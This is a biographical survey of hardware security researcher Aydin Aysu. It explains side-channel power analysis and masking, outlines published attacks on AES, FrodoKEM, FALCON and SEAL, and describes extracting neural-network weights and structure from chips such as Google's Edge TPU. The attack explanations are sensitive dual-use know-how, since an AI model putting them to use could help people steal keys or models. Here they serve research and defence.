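# Aydin Aysu: career and research in hardware security

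## Education, posts and awards, 2004 to 2026

Aydin Aysu is a computer engineer who studies how chips leak secret data and how designers can prevent it. He is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at North Carolina State University (NC State) in Raleigh, where he leads HECTOR, a hardware security research laboratory. He also founded and runs MithrilAI, a start-up that develops secure hardware for AI. Most of his research concerns side channels, which are physical by-products of computing, such as a chip's power use, electromagnetic emission or running time, that reveal secret data. He first worked on hardware for cryptography. In about 2019 he began applying the same methods to chips that run neural networks, and since 2024 he has also worked with others on hardware that could let outsiders check how companies develop AI.

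Aysu has been an associate professor since 2024, according to his CV of October 2025, which dates his assistant professorship to 2018–2024. He still used the earlier title in his CV of May 2024. Some university pages are out of date. NC State's quantum research site still lists him as an assistant professor on its page *Aydin Aysu*, above a list of papers from 2026. When the department announced his latest award on its news page in September 2026, it described him as the leader of the HECTOR Lab.

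### From video circuits to cryptography

Aysu earned a BSc in microelectronics engineering with a minor in mathematics (2004–2008) and an MSc in electronics engineering (2008–2010), both at Sabancı University in Istanbul. His early research was mostly on video. For his master's thesis he designed a hardware encoder for H.264, a video compression standard, and he also worked on reducing the energy such circuits use. The one exception was a 2010 paper in which he and three Sabancı colleagues, including Erkay Savaş, presented fast circuits for three of the candidates for SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of data. Ten years later, Aysu and Savaş co-authored another paper, which won a best paper award.

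From 2010 to 2012 Aysu was a digital design engineer at Vestek, a research and development company in Istanbul. He worked on estimating and adjusting depth in 3D television pictures, and took designs from a software description to a commercial product on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Much of his later research uses FPGAs to prototype circuits, and he has also studied the problems that arise when several cloud customers share one.

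Aysu moved into security with his doctorate in computer engineering at Virginia Tech (2012–2016), under Patrick Schaumont in the Secure Embedded Systems Lab. His thesis, *Resource-Constrained and Resource-Efficient Modern Cryptosystem Design*, is about fitting cryptography into devices with little circuit area or energy to spare. In the summer of 2014 he interned with Qualcomm's Product Security Initiative in San Diego, where he designed authentication protocols around physical unclonable functions. These are circuits whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing variations and can therefore identify a chip. The internship led to a US patent, granted to him and Xu Guo in November 2016.

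Aysu was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Texas at Austin from 2016 to 2018, advised by Mohit Tiwari and Michael Orshansky. Side channels became his main subject there, particularly those in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. He joined NC State in 2018.

### HECTOR and the teaching of hardware security

HECTOR stands for Hardware Cybersecurity Research. Aysu counted 12 PhD students in October 2025, while HECTOR Lab's *Members* lists ten doctoral candidates and one master's student. Their projects follow the laboratory's two main lines of research. Some students look for side channels in post-quantum algorithms or build efficient circuits for those algorithms, while others try to extract neural networks from the chips that run them or to protect those chips. A smaller group studies fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip so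 that it makes mistakes the attacker can exploit.

Students first-author most of the laboratory's papers, and several former members contributed to the research described later. Anuj Dubey (at HECTOR 2018–2023) worked on protecting neural network hardware and then joined the security company Cycuity. Emre Karabulut (2019–2024), who worked mainly on post-quantum signatures, is now at Microsoft. Furkan Aydin (2019–2024) became head of engineering at MithrilAI, and Seetal Potluri, a former postdoctoral researcher, is an assistant professor at the University at Albany. By October 2025 Aysu had listed 24 journal articles and 55 conference papers, and he reported securing more than $5.8 million in research funding. In May 2024 he gave the total as $3.6 million, including a personal share of $2.5 million.

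In fall 2018, his first semester at NC State, Aysu started a course on cryptographic hardware design. It covers hardware attacks in general, but its distinguishing feature is practical work with post-quantum systems. He started it because, as he explained in NC State's *Who Is Teaching the Next Generation of Cryptographic Hardware Experts?*, new cryptography takes years to standardize and deploy, and today's students will have to build it. Demand was high enough that the department enlarged the class. Aysu said then that he was "not aware of any other classes" with that explicit focus; in his CVs he goes further and calls it the first course ever on quantum-secure cryptographic hardware. He counted 67 students over the four fall terms from 2018 to 2021. This specialist course is small compared with his undergraduate class in logic design, which had reached more than 700 sophomores by 2025.

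Aysu presented a paper about the course in May 2019 at GLSVLSI, the Great Lakes Symposium on VLSI, a conference on chip design. It won the best paper award in the track on microelectronic systems education, though biographies usually list the prize next to his research awards. The paper was meant to give other universities an outline, including the equipment and materials that hands-on teaching requires. Aysu wanted to put the course online next. Since 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, has supported his project for a cloud-based platform for teaching hardware security, and a paper on such a platform, CHASE, followed in 2026. In 2024, according to NC State, he and Florence Martin, a professor of learning, design and technology, also taught at a camp that prepares North Carolina teachers to introduce cybersecurity in their classrooms.

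### Awards and grants

The NSF's CAREER award, a five-year grant for young faculty, did the most to set the direction of Aysu's research. NC State announced the $438,000 grant on March 17, 2020, for a project called "Physical Side-Channels Beyond Cryptography" (*Aysu receives NSF CAREER Award*, 2020). Researchers had spent two decades working out how to measure and block leaks from cryptographic chips, and Aysu proposed to do the same for deep neural networks, where the secret is the network itself. NC State described three research tasks. Aysu would first design neural network components that resist side-channel attacks. He would then build these into a high-level synthesis framework, software that generates circuits from a more abstract description, so that engineers could produce protected hardware automatically. Finally, he would measure how much security the protections gave and how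 much overhead they added.

Aysu had funding for this line of work before the CAREER grant. In 2019 the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, began funding a study of power attacks on neural networks, with $210,000 over three years. The same year, soon after his arrival, the NSF gave him a smaller starting grant of about $175,000 for processor instructions that would run post-quantum cryptography securely. In 2022 Google gave him a Research Scholar award of $60,000 to demonstrate and mitigate vulnerabilities in its Edge Tensor Processing Units, small chips that run neural networks outside data centers.

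Ahmet Can Mert, Karabulut, Aysu and three others won the 2020 best paper award at DATE, a large European conference on design automation, for a paper on flexible hardware for a calculation that many post-quantum schemes depend on. Two more papers were named "top picks" in hardware and embedded security, a distinction that covers several years of publications. One, from 2018, describes an attack on post-quantum key exchange, and the other, from 2020, presents neural network hardware with protection against power attacks. Aysu lists two best paper awards in *Dr. Aydin Aysu*, the biography on his laboratory's site. *Aydin Aysu*, a profile from Oxford AIGI, a University of Oxford program on AI governance, adds a third from HASP, a workshop on hardware support for security.

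In 2019 Aysu received NC State's Faculty Research and Professional Development Award, which he lists in his 2024 CV as a grant of about $8,000 to design a tiny microcontroller for lightweight cryptography. Hall (2020) reported in *Aysu and Ozturk Recipients of ECE Faculty Awards* that Aysu had received the R. Ray Bennett Faculty Fellow Award, which supports the research of young faculty in his department. The university chose him from among 39 nominees for its 2021–22 class of Goodnight Early Career Innovators, and named him one of 22 University Faculty Scholars in February 2024.

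Aysu received his most recent award, the Under-40 Innovators Award, on July 27, 2026, in Long Beach from the Design Automation Conference (DAC), a leading meeting on the tools and methods of chip design. According to Sabancı University, the award recognized his work on the security of AI accelerators (chips built to run neural networks fast) and on secure hardware for post-quantum cryptography, and the effect of that work on standards and industry. DAC gives the award to at most five people a year. Its criteria, listed in *Under-40 Innovators Award*, differ from those of his other awards because DAC asks for commercial use or wide adoption and does not accept a nomination that rests only on publications, patents and citations. One of its examples of impact is a start-up built on the nominee's technical leadership, and its list of 2026 winners names Aysu with both NC State and MithrilAI.

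### How power analysis and masking work

Nearly all of this research rests on the fact that a chip's power use depends on the numbers it is processing. A digital circuit holds each bit as a voltage on a wire, and every wire has a small capacitance, which means that it takes charge to raise its voltage. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, the circuit draws that charge from the power supply. When the bit stays as it was, the circuit draws almost nothing. The average power that goes into switching is

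P = α · C · V² · f

where C is the total capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the share of the capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. While a program runs, C, V and f usually stay about the same. α depends on the data. Suppose a chip clears a four-bit register to 0000 and then loads a number into it. Loading 7, which is 0111 in binary, flips three bits; loading 8, which is 1000, flips only one and takes less power. Engineers call the number of 1s in a binary number its Hamming weight, and it often predicts power use well.

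An attacker with a probe on the device can record its power use many millions of times a second. The series of measurements taken during a computation is called a trace. In a single trace, electrical noise and the activity of the rest of the chip usually hide the effect of one small number. Averaging helps because it divides the random noise by the square root of the number of traces, so 10,000 traces reduce it a hundredfold.

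A standard test for leaks works this way. The tester records one set of traces while the device processes the same fixed input again and again, and another while it processes random inputs. For each instant in the recording, the tester then computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average power in the two sets, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. If the data had no influence on power, t would go beyond 4.5 in either direction less than once in 100,000 instants. Waszkiewicz (2026), in *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, applied the test to an FPGA running AES, the most widely used encryption standard, with 20,000 traces per configuration. The power traces crossed the threshold at 84 points and the electromagnetic traces at 10. A result like this proves that the device leaks something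 about its data. It does not yet give anyone the key.

To get the key, the attacker needs traces from many different inputs and a way to test guesses. The tutorial *Hacker guide to deep learning side channel attacks* also stresses the need for many different inputs. In AES with a 128-bit (16-byte) key, the chip combines one byte of the message with one byte of the key early in the encryption and looks the result up in a fixed, public table. The attacker knows the messages but not the key. A key byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker tries each one, calculating what the table would return for every message if the guess were right and recording that number's Hamming weight. This gives 256 lists of predictions, and the attacker compares each list with the measured power at each instant. For the right guess, predictions and measurements rise and fall together when the chip handles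 the number from the table. This match largely disappears for wrong guesses because the table scrambles the predictions. Finding all 16 bytes this way takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key, and requires no weakness in the mathematics of AES.

Masking is the main countermeasure in Aysu's work. The designer splits each secret into random shares, so that no single share reveals it. Suppose the secret is 5 and the chip uses arithmetic modulo 16, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 15. If the chip randomly picks 11 as the first share, the second must be 10, because 11 + 10 = 21, which is 5 after subtracting 16. On the next run, the shares might be 3 and 2. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, whatever the secret is. Its average power use is therefore the same for every secret, so the attacker has nothing to match guesses against.

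The chip must also compute without ever putting the shares back together. Addition is easy. To add 4 to the secret, it adds 4 to one share: 15 and 10 make 25, which leaves 9. Multiplication is harder. If the secrets a and b have shares a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, their product is

ab = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

and the order in which the circuit adds these terms matters. A careless design that starts with a₁b₁ + a₂b₁ has just computed a · b₁, which is always 0 when a is 0, so the secret leaks again. Designers prevent this by adding fresh random numbers along the way, and they pay for it in circuit area, time and random bits.

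Even a correct design with two shares has a limit, because an attacker can study both shares at once. If the secret is 15, the two shares are always opposites in binary, such as 0011 and 1100, so together they always contain four 1s. If the secret is 0, the total varies between zero and eight. The average is four in both cases, but the difference in spread reveals the secret. Measuring spread through noise takes many more traces than measuring an average. Each further share increases the number of traces needed and makes the circuit larger.

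## Research on cryptographic hardware, from 2012

For his doctorate, Aysu looked for ciphers and protocols that would fit into sensors, contactless cards and identification tags, where AES can be too large. He later tried to speed up post-quantum signatures. From his postdoctoral years on, he also attacked post-quantum cryptography through its side channels. These attacks exploit how a chip or program carries out a calculation and do not break the mathematical problem a scheme's security depends on.

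### Encryption and identification on very small devices

The US National Security Agency published the cipher SIMON in 2013 as an alternative to AES that needs less hardware. SIMON splits a block of data into two halves and mixes them over many rounds. Each new bit depends on only four bits of data and one bit of the key, which the circuit combines with one AND and three XORs. (An XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ.) A designer can therefore build the few gates needed for one bit and reuse them for the others.

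*SIMON Says, Break the Area Records for Symmetric Key Block Ciphers* (Aysu, Gulcan and Schaumont, 2014) describes a compact FPGA circuit for the block cipher SIMON. With a 128-bit key, the circuit took up 36 slices, the small blocks of logic that make up an FPGA. AES needed the equivalent of 264, and PRESENT, a standardized low-cost cipher, needed 117. The same SIMON hardware could both encrypt and decrypt, but it was slow because it processed one bit per clock cycle. This version of SIMON has 68 rounds that each produce 64 new bits, so a block takes more than 4,000 cycles. The code has been public since August 2014 as OpenCores' *simon_core*. A product would also need protection against side channels, which adds to the area.

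The following year Aysu and four co-authors presented a complete authentication protocol at CHES, a leading conference on cryptographic hardware. The protocol lets a server and a small device prove their identities to each other without revealing to an eavesdropper which device is taking part. ECRYPT-EU's *Privacy Preserving Authentication for Lightweight Devices* (2015) highlighted this definition of privacy, which protects the devices from outsiders but relies on a trusted server.

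The device gets its secret from its own SRAM memory, which serves as a physical unclonable function. At power-up, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A few cells change between power-ups, so the device uses an error-correcting procedure called a fuzzy extractor to get the same secret from slightly different readings. It can also use these changes to generate the fresh random numbers the protocol needs. The device then combines the secret with random challenges to produce answers that nobody without the secret can predict.

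Aysu, Gulcan and colleagues (2015) built three prototypes of a private protocol, which they also proved secure. Two ran as software on a small processor, one at a 64-bit security level and the other at 128 bits. The third reached 128 bits with a hardware accelerator. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously taken a private protocol of this kind from design to evaluation.

### Lattices, and attacks with one trace

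By 2015 Aysu was also working on lattice-based cryptography, a family of post-quantum schemes whose security rests on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. In a common version, a device publishes a table of random numbers A and the result

b = A · s + e (mod q)

where s is a secret list of numbers, e is a list of small random errors, and q is the modulus. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, nobody knows an efficient method, even on a quantum computer.

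Two devices can use such equations to agree on a key over a public network. They normally pick a new secret for each session, so an attacker gets only one power trace of each secret, whereas power analysis can require thousands. In a paper at the 2018 HOST conference on hardware security, Aysu and colleagues presented a "horizontal attack" that works with one trace because the device handles each secret number many times within a session.

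Multiplying A by s multiplies each number in s by every number in a column of A. In one version of the scheme FrodoKEM, A has 640 rows, so a single trace records each secret number being multiplied by 640 public ones. The attacker tests guesses as in the attack on AES, but against 640 moments in one trace, which is statistically much like having 640 short traces. There are few guesses to try because the schemes draw their secret numbers from a narrow range around zero. A longer version of the study, with Furkan Aydin as first author, followed in 2021 and also covered key encapsulation, in which one device chooses a key and sends it to the other in encrypted form.

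Masking some of a design's calculations does not always stop the design from leaking secrets. In 2025 Martin Schmid, Giuseppe Manzoni, Aysu and Elif Bilge Kavun attacked an FPGA version of FrodoKEM that masked only the matrix multiplication and addition. According to their abstract in North Carolina State University's *Publications*, they used specially crafted inputs to make the chip's power use depend directly on the secret, and recovered rows of the secret matrix with at most 10,000 traces. The attack exploits the implementation and gives no reason to doubt the mathematics of FrodoKEM, which German, French and Dutch agencies recommend.

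### The number theoretic transform

Many lattice schemes save space by replacing the large table A with polynomials, so their main computation is polynomial multiplication. The number theoretic transform (NTT) speeds this up by evaluating each polynomial at a set of special points. The device then multiplies the values at each point and converts the results back into a polynomial.

For example, 1 + x and 2 + 2x can be multiplied in a toy system where numbers wrap around at 5 and x² counts as −1. After wrapping, the polynomials equal 3 and 1 at x = 2, and 4 and 3 at x = 3. Their products are 3 at the first point and 12, which wraps to 2, at the second. The only polynomial of the form a + bx with those values is 4x, which ordinary multiplication also gives. This method needs far fewer multiplications when the polynomials are long. With 1,024 coefficients, the ordinary method takes 1,048,576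 multiplications. A fast NTT takes about 5,120, so two transforms, the pointwise products and the conversion back take about 16,400 in total.

Schemes differ in polynomial length and modulus, so a circuit made for one may be useless for another, and standards were still changing when Aysu's group took up the problem. The hardware that won the best paper award at DATE in 2020 was flexible for this reason. Ahmet Can Mert, Emre Karabulut, Aysu and colleagues followed it with a longer study of flexible design methods and a survey of a decade of NTT software. In the survey, they sorted programs by processor type, optimization goal, and protection against physical attacks.

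The NTT is also important for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital, for example, could have a cloud company analyze patient records that the company cannot read. Aysu's group has published several attacks on SEAL, Microsoft's open-source library for homomorphic encryption, including RevEAL, presented at DATE in 2022. In a later paper, Aydin and Aysu attacked the step in which SEAL generates its secret key.

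Every coefficient of that key is −1, 0 or 1. SEAL stores −1 as one less than the modulus, a large number with many 1s in binary, while 0 has none, so the two are easy to tell apart by power use. Aydin and Aysu trained machine-learning models to recognize the values during the NTT. From a single trace of an ARM Cortex-M4F, a common small processor, they correctly identified 98.3% of the coefficients when the compiler had not optimized the code and 98.6% when it had, according to North Carolina State University. The optimized program leaked through different operations, so it needed a separate attack. Random delays, a low-overhead defence meant to make traces harder to compare, did not prevent the attack.

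At that accuracy, about 15 in every thousand coefficients are wrong, and the attacker still has to correct them. The attacker must also be near the device when it creates the key. That device normally belongs to the owner of the data, so the attack gives a cloud company no new way to read what its customers send.

### Breaking and protecting FALCON

FALCON is a lattice-based digital signature scheme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it in 2022 as one of its post-quantum standards, largely because its signatures and public keys are small. The private key contains two polynomials with small coefficients, f and g, and the public key is

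h = g / f (mod q)

Finding f and g from h is a hard lattice problem. To sign a message, the device hashes the message with a random number to get a polynomial c, then uses the private key to find two short polynomials s₁ and s₂ for which s₁ + s₂h = c. Anyone can check these two polynomials, but finding them requires the private key.

Early in the process, the device multiplies c by f. FALCON does this with the fast Fourier transform, which is related to the NTT but uses floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. Floating-point arithmetic is unusual in cryptography. *FALCON Down*, which Karabulut and Aysu presented at DAC in 2021, described the first published side-channel attack on FALCON. The message and the random number are both public, so the attacker can calculate c. Only f is then unknown in the multiplication, so the attacker can test guesses about it.

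A floating-point number here has 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent (the size of the number) and 52 for the mantissa (its digits). Trying all 2⁶⁴ combinations is infeasible, so Karabulut and Aysu recovered the three parts separately and split the mantissa further. They still got false matches. Suppose the known number is 5. If the secret is 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary; if the secret is 6, it is 30, or 11110. Both products contain four 1s, so power analysis cannot distinguish them. They therefore kept the best guesses and tested them on the next step, an addition. Adding 1 to each product gives 16, which has a single 1 in binary, and 31, which has five. They called the method "extend-and-prune".

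Karabulut and Aysu tested the attack on FALCON-512, using the reference software from the third round of NIST's competition, compiled without optimization and running on an ARM Cortex-M4. About 10,000 electromagnetic traces were enough to recover the whole key. Most were needed for the sign bit; the exponent and the mantissa additions gave statistically significant results after about a thousand. An attacker who has f can multiply it by h to get g, derive the other parts of the key, and sign any message as the owner. Karabulut and Aysu expected the attack to work on the larger FALCON-1024, which uses the same arithmetic.

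Guerreau and colleagues soon improved on the *FALCON Down* attack in *The Hidden Parallelepiped Is Back Again*, halving the required number of traces to about 5,000. They also found a separate leak in the part of the program that draws random numbers. Aysu presented *FALCON Down* to NIST on November 29, 2022.

*FALCON Down* ended with a call for countermeasures, and at the time no masked version of FALCON existed. In 2024, Karabulut and Aysu published the first masked hardware for its floating-point multiplication. A mantissa represents a number from 1 up to 2, so the product of two can be anything up to 4. If the product reaches 2, the circuit has to shift the digits by one place and raise the exponent. This is awkward to mask because whether to shift depends on the secret, and the circuit has to select the correct result without combining the shares. Karabulut and Aysu designed masked components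 for this selection, integer multiplication, carries and zero detection. They proved the components secure in a formal model and found no leak of the targeted kind in 10 million measurements on an FPGA.

According to figures published by North Carolina State University, masking makes the multiplier 5.42 to 43.31 times as large and cuts its throughput by a factor of 2 to 440, depending on the design. A competing software version made multiplication 23 times slower and addition 35 times slower with two shares. According to Karabulut and Aysu, it still leaked in its developers' own tests. Their hardware masks only multiplication, so a full signing chip would need masking elsewhere too.

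FALCON's reference software spends 72% of its signing time drawing random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Karabulut and Aysu moved the core of this task to hardware and left the parts that need flexibility in software. This made the sampling up to 9.83 times faster and signing as a whole 2.7 times faster. Even instant sampling could not have made signing more than about 3.6 times faster, because the other 28% of the work would remain. In 2025 Rahul Magesh, Modini Ayyagari, Sharath Pendyala and Aysu compared circuits for FALCON's 64-bit multiplications. On an FPGA, the smallest circuit used 19.2% less area than a plain design, and a different circuit saved the most energy, 35.9%.

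### From thousands of traces to one

Jinyi Qiu and Aysu then found a leak that an attacker can exploit with only one trace. SHIFT SNARE, which they released in 2025, attacks key generation, when the device draws the coefficients of f and g at random. To avoid revealing secrets through its running time, the program replaces some yes-or-no decisions with arithmetic. It shifts a 64-bit number to the right by 63 places, which leaves only the top bit, and then negates the result. A top bit of 0 gives 0, and a top bit of 1 gives −1, which a computer stores as 64 ones. The protection against timing attacks therefore creates the largest possible difference in Hamming weight, 0 against 64.

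Qiu and Aysu attacked both the reference and the optimized third-round software on a Cortex-M4. They estimated a 99.99994654% chance of recovering an entire FALCON-512 key from a single power trace. Their 500,000 tests were too few to count such rare failures directly, but the leak is clearly very strong. The main obstacle for an attacker is that the trace must be recorded while the device generates its key, which may happen only once, perhaps in the factory.

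*NTT-PEEL* (Qiu and Aysu, 2026) removed much of that obstacle. FALCON also uses the NTT, in both key generation and signing, and the step that brings numbers back below the modulus leaks a little about each one. Because the numbers in successive stages of an NTT depend on one another, Qiu and Aysu could combine these partial leaks by working forward and backward through the stages. They then used standard lattice algorithms to narrow down the rest. With one trace, the attack left about 2²⁴ (17 million) possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search. In 2021 Karabulut and Aysu had suggested that FALCON's Fourier transform might leak less than an NTT, because their attack needed 10,000 traces and other researchers had broken NTTs with one. The newer result fits that suggestion, but FALCON uses both transforms, so it is still open to attack through the NTT.

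*On the Physical Security of Falcon* (Schönauer, 2024) likewise describes the published attacks as targeting implementation weaknesses. Engineers can fix these without changing the scheme, though FALCON makes that hard. In *FIPS 206 Status Update* (2025), Perlner acknowledged for NIST that floating-point arithmetic can complicate side-channel protection. NIST planned to allow key generation without floating-point arithmetic and asked for views on doing the same for signing.

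The standard, FIPS 206, is late. NIST staff had basically finished the draft in 2025, and Houlès and Heckmann (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimization of the Gaussian Sampler in the FN-DSA Post-Quantum Signature Scheme*, date its submission for approval to August of that year. NIST had still not released it for public comment a year later, when Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*, announced support for FALCON in a widely used security library. Houlès and Heckmann expect the final version in 2026 or 2027. Even without a final standard, the blockchain Algorand has let account holders sign with FALCON-1024 since August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Algorand's 2027 Quantum Goal Extends Beyond Account Signatures* (2026).

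## Research on hardware that runs AI models, from 2019

A neural network's hyperparameters are the settings that define its structure, such as the type and size of each layer, and its weights are the numbers set during training. Model extraction means recovering enough of either to copy the model.

Training a model can require a lot of computing and labelled data, which a thief avoids by extracting the finished model. Extraction also makes a model easier to fool. Someone who has the weights of a spam filter, for instance, can test messages against a private copy until one gets through. Models in cameras, phones and other devices outside data centers are the most exposed to power and electromagnetic attacks, because anyone who buys the device can put a probe on the chip.

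### From keys to weights

Lejla Batina and colleagues had already extracted neural networks from small general-purpose processors when Aysu's group began working on the subject. In *MaskedNet* (2019), Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu turned to dedicated hardware and presented what they described as the first defence. Rosario Cammarota, the only co-author from outside NC State, worked at Intel.

Each neuron in a network computes

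a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's its weights, b a learned constant called the bias, and f a simple function that turns the sum into an output. An attacker who chooses the inputs knows the x's. The weights take the place of the secret key.

The network in the MaskedNet study recognized handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. It had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and every weight was +1 or −1, a simplification that suits small devices. The circuit, built on an FPGA, adds the pixels in pairs and then adds those sums in pairs. After these two rounds, a register holds the sum of four pixels, each with a plus or minus sign set by its weight. If the pixels are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the weights are +1, +1, −1 and +1, the register holds 40.

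Four such weights have only 16 possible combinations, so the attacker can test every guess, as in the attack on AES. For each guess, the attacker predicts how many bits change in the register. The attacker can reuse the same traces for the next four weights, and so on through the network. One wrong guess, with all four signs reversed, also matched the measurements. Negating a binary number flips nearly all its bits, so when one negated number replaces another, about as many bits change as before. Dubey and colleagues expected this false match and did not consider it an obstacle.

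The demonstration on four weights took about 45,000 traces. In the main evaluation, an attack on the protected design with its masking switched off succeeded after 200 traces. Both figures come from a laboratory board with little electrical noise, and attacking a real product would probably take more traces.

### MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET

MaskedNet splits each pixel a into two shares, a random number r and the difference a − r. The circuit adds up the two sets of shares separately, so no intermediate sum depends on the weights in a predictable way. It also masks the function f and the final comparison that picks the most likely digit. For example, it checks whether a₁ + a₂ is at least b₁ + b₂ by finding the sign of (a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁), without computing either original sum.

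This kind of masking works in cryptography because the numbers wrap around. In an ordinary neural network they do not, so a − r can be negative, and its sign reveals something about the pixel value a. If r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, the difference is positive 78% of the time for a pixel value of 200, but only 20% of the time for a value of 50. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu hid the sign bit with gates designed to use about the same power whatever their output, rather than masking it. A statistical test could still distinguish the two signs after 40,000 traces.

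The masked parts withstood an ordinary attack with 100,000 traces. A second-order attack, which exploits both shares at once, succeeded with about 3,700 traces. All three of the group's designs have only two shares.

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) closes the sign-bit gap by masking every operation. It breaks the whole calculation into XOR and AND gates and splits each bit into two shares whose XOR is the secret. XOR gates can process the shares separately, while AND gates need fresh random bits. If two signals reach a gate before the random bit that should separate them, the gate can briefly combine a₀b₀ with a₀b₁, giving a₀b, which depends on the secret b. BoMaNet therefore has extra registers that hold signals back until the others have arrived.

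The masked adder took 100 clock cycles, and each addition in a neuron's sum needs the result of the one before. Waiting for each result would have made the network hundreds of times slower. The circuit works on 101 neurons in rotation and starts one addition per cycle, which is why the hidden layers have 1,010 neurons, a multiple of 101. Masking added 3.5% to the running time but made the circuit 5.9 times as large. Storing the unfinished sums took up more than 60% of the extra area.

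In a test with 2 million traces, BoMaNet showed no leak except in the first phase of the calculation. Dubey and colleagues attributed that signal to the input pixels, which are not secret in their setting. The measurements took a week and filled 28 terabytes.

BoMaNet's area multiplied by its running time is about 80 times MaskedNet's, mostly because MaskedNet performs up to 1,024 additions at once and BoMaNet performs one at a time. The unprotected versions of the two designs already differed by a factor of nearly 70. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu attributed the gap to the overhead of masking everything, but complete masking increased the product only a little more than partial masking did, about sixfold in BoMaNet compared with fivefold in MaskedNet.

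For the third design, *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), the group changed the network to suit the defence. They trained networks whose numbers wrap around, as in cryptography. In a toy system that wraps at 16, −3 becomes 13, and there is no sign bit left to leak. The additions can then use arithmetic shares like MaskedNet's, which take less hardware. A 15-bit adder masked in BoMaNet's style needs about 716 lookup tables (small blocks of FPGA logic) and 45 random bits per cycle. ModuloNET needs only a second ordinary adder, with 5 to 10 lookup tables, and 15 random bits. It keeps XOR-based shares for comparisons and converts between the two kinds.

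The change lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.27 percentage points to 98.77% on handwritten digits and by 0.77 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. The value at which numbers wrap must be high enough to keep different sums distinct. Designers choose it from the training data, so inputs very different from that data could cause mistakes.

| Design | Lookup tables, unprotected → masked | Flip-flops (one-bit memories) | Clock cycles per image | Traces without a first-order leak |
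|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 20,296 → 55,508 | 18,733 → 33,290 | 3,192 → 7,248 | 100,000, but the sign bit leaks at 40,000 |
| BoMaNet | 1,833 → 9,833 | 1,125 → 7,624 | 2.85 million → 2.94 million | 2 million, except in the input phase |
| ModuloNET | 1,833 → 5,635 | 1,125 → 5,009 | 2.91 million → 2.91 million | 2 million, on a smaller network |

ModuloNET uses about 43% fewer lookup tables and 34% fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet at nearly the same speed. Dubey and colleagues also gave security proofs for its masked components in a formal model that allows for badly timed signals. They ran the leakage tests on a version with 64 neurons per hidden layer because the full network took 1.9 seconds per image at the slow clock speed used for measurement. The circuit computes one neuron at a time, so a larger network mostly repeats the same steps, but the full design has not been tested in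 the same way.

All three defences protect weights and assume the attacker knows the hyperparameters. ModuloNET's threat model also excludes attackers who first record signal patterns, called templates, from known calculations. Aysu's next major attack used templates to find hyperparameters.

### TPUXtract

Google keeps the internal design of its Edge TPU secret. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) showed how to recover the structure of neural networks running on the chip from its electromagnetic emissions. Ashley Kurian, a doctoral student at NC State, led the study, and Aysu was the senior author.

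Each layer of a network produces a characteristic signal that depends on the layer's hyperparameters. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, these include the number and size of the filters and how far they move at each step. Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 possible configurations for a layer. Most earlier attacks used a machine-learning model trained in advance to recognize a limited set of networks, and they failed on networks outside that set.

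Preparing for every network is impossible, because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, which determine the size of its input. A two-layer network has about 30 million possible configurations, and a 28-layer network like MobileNet V1 has more than 10¹⁰⁴.

TPUXtract avoids this problem by working on one layer at a time and making its templates during the attack. The attacker runs the possible versions of the first layer on the same kind of chip and finds the one whose signal best matches the victim's. The attacker then keeps that layer fixed and repeats the process for each later layer. For MobileNet V1, this takes about 155,000 templates, each of which needs only one trace.

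Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 18 published models for tasks such as recognizing objects and estimating people's poses. On average, it identified 99.91% of the hyperparameters correctly. It made no mistakes on 14 of the models, including MobileNet V3 and Inception V3, and scored 99.4% on ResNet-50. The errors were small. For example, it got one of MobileNet V2's 308 hyperparameters wrong, identifying a layer of 965 neurons as having 963.

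The attack depends on strong assumptions. The attacker needs physical access to the device while it runs the victim's model, must know which software framework it uses, and must be able to run chosen models on the same setup. The attack takes about three hours per layer, so it would take three and a half days for MobileNet V1 and about a month for the largest model tested, which has 242 layers.

In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones. The signal shows that such a layer exists, but does not directly show where its second input comes from. An attacker who can set parts of the victim's model to zero can work out the connection if the layer adds its inputs, but not if it joins them end to end. In the main tests, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly, so the accuracy figure does not measure how well an attacker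 can find them. They did show that a wrong guess does not spoil the results for later layers.

TPUXtract recovers a model's structure but not its weights. Aysu's claim in NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* goes further than the paper. He said that the team used the stolen details to "recreate the functional AI model, or a very close surrogate of that model." A structure without weights is an untrained network, and the 99.91% measures how many layer settings the attack identified, not how often a copy would give the same answers as the original. Aysu and his co-authors had written in the BoMaNet paper that hyperparameters alone would not let an attacker without training data or enough computing power clone a model. An attacker who has data can still train a substitute with the same design, or use the structure as the starting point for an attack on the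 weights.

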